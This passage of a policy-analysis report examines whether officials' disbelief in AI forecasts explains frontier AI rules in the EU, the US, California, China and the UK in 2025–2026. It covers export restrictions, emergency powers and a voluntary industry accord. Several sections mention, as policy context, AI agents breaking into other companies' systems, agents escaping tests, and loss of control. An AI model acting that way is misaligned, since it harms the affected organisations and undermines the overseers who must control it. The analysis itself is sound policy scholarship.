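These arguments are strong reasons to write permanent rules carefully, but weaker reasons to delay a temporary order, because a court can lift the order a week later but can't undo a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act sensibly puts most of the deliberation before and after the emergency. It gives the under secretary 180 days to make the main rules with public comment, lets the Commerce Secretary act at once when a danger is imminent, and requires the Secretary to defend the decision afterwards. The 180-day deadline is optimistic, since federal agencies often take more than a year to write a major rule.

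### Which timetables are fast enough

The three unreleased models that Kaplan described in December date from August, September and November 2026, so Anthropic had a new one about every six weeks. If that is a fair guide, a regulator has about six weeks to act on a model while it is still the company's best. All the reporting deadlines fit within that period, although California's takes up more than a third of it. An emergency order could also fit, if the law already provided for one. An EU delegated act would take at least two six-week intervals, a change to California's definitions would take about nine, and the SAFE AI Act draft's 18-month delay would last about thirteen. With AI doing most of the research, the intervals could be shorter still.

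Slow lawmaking makes rules obsolete only when they depend on details of the technology, such as a number of operations or a list of tests. A duty to report break-ins, a power to halt a model and protection for whistleblowers all remain useful when a better model appears. A statute that takes two years to pass can still work if it passes before officials need it and gives them powers they can use in two days. The United States has no emergency power designed for frontier AI, only proposals for one, so federal officials would again have to improvise if AI agents attacked another company tomorrow.

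If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the slower timetables will have done little harm, and a few of them will have prevented mistakes. Short reporting deadlines would take up some of developers' staff time, and an emergency power might go unused for decades. The serious mistake would be to adopt a rule quickly that is hard to remove, and an order that expires after 45 days avoids this.

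## Whether disbelief explains the rules

A law that starts a developer's duties at release and gives companies 18 months to comply is weak evidence that its drafters disbelieved the developers' forecasts, because many drafters who believed them would have written much the same law. A provision is evidence of disbelief only to the extent that believers would have been less likely to write it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of drafters who reject the forecasts would start the duties at release, and that 75% of those who accept them would too, out of habit or because a lobbyist persuaded them. A reader who began with even odds that the drafter was a disbeliever should then put the probability at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%.

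If disbelief explains the rules, drafters who don't expect AI to do AI research should leave it out of a first draft, before any company asks them to, and add it when they change their minds. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no duties on general-purpose models for lobbyists to remove, and the EU added some after ChatGPT appeared. But drafters who had never considered the subject would have done the same, so we can't use this record to distinguish disbelief from inattention. It is more useful for distinguishing both from other causes.

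### What the rival explanations predict

If industry lobbying weakened the rules, strict clauses should appear in early drafts and disappear later, starting with the expensive ones. This has happened several times. California and New York both dropped outside audits from their bills, and New York also dropped its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The legislators who wrote those clauses had clearly thought about the danger, so their own disbelief can't explain the deletions, although their colleagues' disbelief may have made the clauses easier to trade away.

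Europe has similar cases. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, tried to replace binding duties on the largest models with codes of conduct. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI did this even though it expected transformative AI more firmly than almost anyone it was lobbying, so a company that believes the forecast can still ask for a law that ignores it.

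An official who thinks AI will decide whether the United States or China leads the world may become more lenient towards domestic developers as the forecasts become more convincing, because losing would do more harm. If disbelief were the main cause of lenient rules, belief should make them stricter. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025) describes the country as being in "the earliest days of this technological revolution" and in a race with adversaries for supremacy. It concludes that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. Someone who thought AI unimportant would be unlikely to argue this way.

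The race explains less about why the administration restricted American models in June 2026. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A government concerned only with winning would have had little reason to take that risk.

If the EU's legal basis explains why duties begin at the market, they should begin there even for dangers lawmakers fully accept. Genetic engineering offers a test. On 23 April 1990 the European Community adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms. It used its internal market power for the directive on releasing them and selling products that contain them. It used its power to protect the environment for the directive on laboratories, whose rules apply before anything leaves the building. So lawmakers who worried about laboratories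 found a second legal basis. The environmental power would fit AI awkwardly, and another might not have worked either, but the legal constraint was looser than the AI Act's structure suggests. The Act's legal basis also stayed the same from 2021 to 2024, while the Act gained its duties on general-purpose models, so something else must explain that change.

If regulators write release rules out of habit from product-safety law, then even people who are sure of the danger will propose a certificate or a license to sell. Senator Schiff did so with his license to release. Amodei also began with release, and asked for control of internal use only after the break-ins of 2026. Neither man disbelieved the forecasts. A rule triggered by release is therefore very poor evidence of what its author expected from AI, and some believers may change the trigger only after an accident.

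If concern with content explains China's rules, they should be strict wherever many people read what a machine writes and few elsewhere, and their wording supports this. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Chinese regulators already required security assessments from online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", and they later applied the same test to generative AI. They wrote that phrase for ordinary websites and apps, so it can't have come from their view of advanced AI. Disbelief alone would also predict light regulation, but China has the strictest approval procedure in force. Even after officials warned of loss of control, the next draft rules dealt with emotional dependence on chatbots, as one would expect from an internet regulator whose main job is content.

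### California in 2024 and 2025

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, so comparing them holds the governor, the author and the state constant.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This complaint is close to the ordinary-technology view that AI's danger depends on its use. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading, and he worried about discouraging innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's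 50 leading AI companies.

SB 53 kept a compute threshold and added a revenue test for its heavier duties, which narrows the target further. Its requirements still don't depend on where a system is used. If the complaint about size had decided the matter, SB 53 should have used something other than size. The bill was easier to sign because it left out SB 1047's strict duties, from compulsory audits to the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which would have burdened developers most.

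After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to advise him on frontier models. Their June 2025 report found that evidence for weapons risks and for loss of control had grown in the few months since their draft. Newsom therefore had more reason to believe in the danger than he did at the time of the veto, yet the bill he then signed was weaker than the one he had rejected.

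That sequence counts against disbelief as the main cause, though less than it seems to. The veto had left California with no frontier AI law, so SB 53 still tightened the state's rules. Newsom could also reasonably claim to be following the advice he had requested, since the academics had recommended transparency. Still, cost to the industry explains the difference between the two texts better than a change in anyone's forecast does.

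Newsom's position in autumn 2026 is a third observation, but it complicates the comparison. He now recommends a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which goes well beyond the bill he vetoed. Any of three things could explain the change. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems by then, which might have changed his mind about the danger. He was also about to leave office, so he had less to fear from companies that might threaten to move. And he may run for president in 2028, when voters will want a president who backs an AI slowdown, according to a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite.

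### An order that ruled out licensing

Federal policy changed within months under a single president. The first step came on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model still under development qualified, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, so that hospitals, banks and utilities could strengthen their defenses early.

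All of this was voluntary. A clause in the order rules out using it to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out the tension between this clause and a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which is the main thing a mandatory regime would need.

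The order doesn't mention loss of control, biological weapons or AI that does AI research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. An official who thought AI was an ordinary technology that had become very good at breaking into computers could have agreed with all of it. The order is therefore good evidence that officials were alarmed about hacking, but almost no evidence that they believed the developers' scenario.

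The order's voluntary form isn't evidence of disbelief either. According to Just Security, the administration would have needed either an existing statutory power, which the order didn't invoke, or a new law from Congress to lawfully create a mandatory scheme. A president certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2027 would have faced the same limit, although he could have asked Congress for the power, which Trump didn't do.

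### Force through an old statute

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department acted as though the limit hardly existed. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but the government published no competing account of the danger.

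Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export regulations let the department confidentially tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it covered every foreigner. It also treated access to a model as an export. This is doubtful because a user in Paris who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". One company had sued by 23 June.

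The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025 on the grounds that it stifled innovation. When officials needed to control a model about a year later, they stretched an older rule that was less suitable. The rescission is fairly good evidence that officials in 2025 didn't expect to need such control so soon.

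Their motive is harder to establish. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the decision, but that it is hard to tell whether the decision was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to designate it a supply chain risk.

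OpenAI's treatment the same month helps to separate two possible motives for the restrictions, hostility to Anthropic and fear of hacking. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that officials approved a broad launch by 8 July. Hostility to Anthropic alone would not explain why the government asked OpenAI to limit its release, and fear of hacking alone would not explain why OpenAI got a request before its launch while Anthropic got an order after its own. Most likely, fear of hacking produced the restrictions and bad relations made Anthropic's harsher, an explanation that does not require belief in superintelligence.

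Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, considers the framework voluntary in name only because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

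### A new name and an accord

On 29 September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other official writing. The reason given in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and in Trump's speeches is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake or merely imitative. That is a more modest claim than the developers' forecast, which the order seems to adopt when read by itself. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social network, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

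The executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" kept an existing statute's definition of AI, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. That definition covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It is broad enough to include a spam filter, so federal agencies may now be running thousands of systems that count as super intelligence under the order, most of them ordinary software.

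Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. That deadline passed on 28 November, and no proposal appears to have become public by 6 December, though Kratsios may have delivered one privately. The text would be informative, because a definition that singled out systems by what they can do would give Congress something to regulate, while one that only renamed the old category would not. The assignment is also informative, because Trump asked for legislative language about a name but none about a power to stop a dangerous model.

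On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its main promises, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), are that each company will adopt strong internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee review what the auditors and the company's own staff report. Some of the companies already did some of this. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) says the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep models from hacking into other systems.

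The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. It does include the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of incidents would grow as the models grew.

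A task force called the Super Intelligence Force then took over. Its leaders warned companies in October not to delay reports of incidents, and one of them began building a reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on hacking, biological risks and "model control and accountability". The last subject goes beyond the June order, so official attention had widened in four months. The group discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

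In early December the companies agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee's first review |

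Companies have 93 days from signing the accord to hire an auditor, which is quick by the standards of legislation. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that misses a date breaks only a voluntary commitment.

### Why the change in language proves little

If disbelief had been holding federal policy back, the government should have become more forceful as its language came to match the developers'. Nearly the opposite happened. The administration forced two models off the market in June, when its official texts described AI mainly as an industry to protect and a hacking risk. By September, every agency had to write "super intelligence", yet the administration signed an accord without penalties. Official language may be a bad measure of what officials think, particularly when the new term came from a poll. But in that case the renaming isn't evidence of belief, and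 there is little other sign that the White House changed its mind.

Too much else changed over the same months. Mythos made hacking an urgent problem in April. The break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, and further incidents followed. In September, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of existential risk, and the heads of both companies began asking to slow down. Voters were angry about data centers, and the accord came five weeks before the midterm elections. At the same meeting, according to Rugaber and colleagues, executives agreed to do more for local schools or energy costs in places with data centers. This suggests that the White House was worried about voters, since money for schools doesn't help prevent an agent from escaping a test.

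The cyber explanation is strongest on timing. It predicts action soon after a model shows dangerous hacking skills, a test that measures hacking, and a leading role for security agencies. All three appeared by June. It accounts less well for the accord's promise to monitor models' alignment and the Super Intelligence Force's decision in October to study the control of models. Incidents can explain both, but so can a change of belief that the incidents caused. If a break-in persuades an official that the developers were right about rogue agents, the incident and the belief both contribute to the policy, and there is no clear way to call one of them the real cause. It is more useful to ask whether belief would have changed policy without an incident. Anthropic sent the White House its forecast in March 2025, and the period from then to April 2026 suggests that belief hadn't changed this White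 House's policy much.

### Belief without binding rules

On the day of the accord, Trump said he would never stifle "a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". This expresses a belief in transformative AI almost word for word, though he gave no date, and he offered it as the reason not to regulate. He added that the United States was leading and had no reason to do anything that might change this, including cooperating much with China. A week earlier, however, the two countries had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents.

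Officials who accept the forecast can prefer voluntary rules for several reasons besides the race. One is the view that outsiders don't understand the models well enough to regulate them. Trump told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for somebody to come in from outside, and that the FBI and other agencies would catch people who misused them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies over regulating them. These claims about competence aren't disbelief, since someone could hold them while expecting superintelligence next year. They are weak claims after 2026, though, because the FBI can't arrest an AI agent and the companies' own controls had failed repeatedly.

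A president may also want discretion. A statute that let the government halt a dangerous model would include criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court, and would bind the president as well as the companies. An unpublished framework, a classified benchmark and the memory of what happened to Anthropic leave him free to decide each case. The Center for American Progress illustrates how this freedom could be abused with a hypothetical in which officials give one political party's national committee early access to a new model and refuse the other's. A desire for discretion predicts a government that intervenes but is secretive and opposes legislation, which is a fair description of the second half of 2026, whereas disbelief predicts one that leaves the models alone.

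Anthropic asked for almost the reverse in its June statement. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair and technically grounded statutory process. The company and the White House therefore disagreed much more about who should hold power, and under what limits, than about whether AI would matter.

Disbelief that humans could lose control of AI can still help explain the rules. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax two weeks before he compared AI to the industrial revolution. A person who expects enormous growth and no loss of control would want to remove obstacles, catch criminals and let companies supervise their own models. These expectations fit his policy better than complete disbelief or complete acceptance of the forecasts. People who want binding rules therefore gain little by persuading officials that AI will be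 powerful. They would have to persuade officials that companies might fail to control it, and the break-ins of 2026 have strengthened that argument more than any forecast has.

### How far disbelief goes in each jurisdiction

The table separates disbelief from the cause that seems to have influenced the rules more. "Disbelief" here includes never having considered the forecast, because the surviving evidence rarely distinguishes the two.

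| Jurisdiction | How much disbelief explains | What explains more | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Much of what the 2021 proposal left out; little of the duties added later | For the market trigger, the internal market power and product law | Working papers from before April 2021 that show whether anyone suggested covering models in development, and why the idea failed |
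| California and New York | Little | The cost of strict duties to developers | Records of who asked for each deletion and what the sponsors got in return |
| US executive | A good deal in 2025; since June 2026, mainly disbelief in loss of control | Hacking, the race with China, voters and a taste for discretion | The unpublished framework, Kratsios's definition, and internal memos on the June letter |
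| China | Little | The state's concern with content, and a regulator built around it | Whether binding standards begin to test for loss of control |
| UK | Some before 2023; little since | Fear of diverging from Washington, and the quarrel over copyright | The draft bill and the advice ministers received about it |

The European entry is the most likely to change. Von der Leyen's recollection that her officials expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050 is this report's best direct evidence of disbelief, but it comes from a speech about a budget. If the working papers show that officials discussed regulating development and gave up because they lacked a legal basis, disbelief would explain much less. Congress has passed no frontier law, and for the years before 2026 inattention remains the best guess as to why.

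Documents show what officials wrote down, which may not be why they acted. An experiment could test the explanation more directly. Researchers could ask several hundred legislators when they expect AI to do most AI research, give a random half of them a serious briefing on the evidence, and then ask both halves whether the law should cover models that companies use only in-house. If the briefing changed the forecasts but not the policy answers, disbelief would be a poor explanation and further briefings would be a waste of time. If it changed both, disbelief would deserve more weight than the table gives it. The survey of local American officials found a party divide over policy, which gives some reason to expect a small effect.

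Events may provide a cruder test. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end in February 2027, soon after a Democratic Congress takes its seats with licensing bills to reintroduce. Hashim and colleagues note that Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If the White House opposed even that, it would more likely be objecting to legal limits on how it controls releases than to government control itself, which it already exercises.
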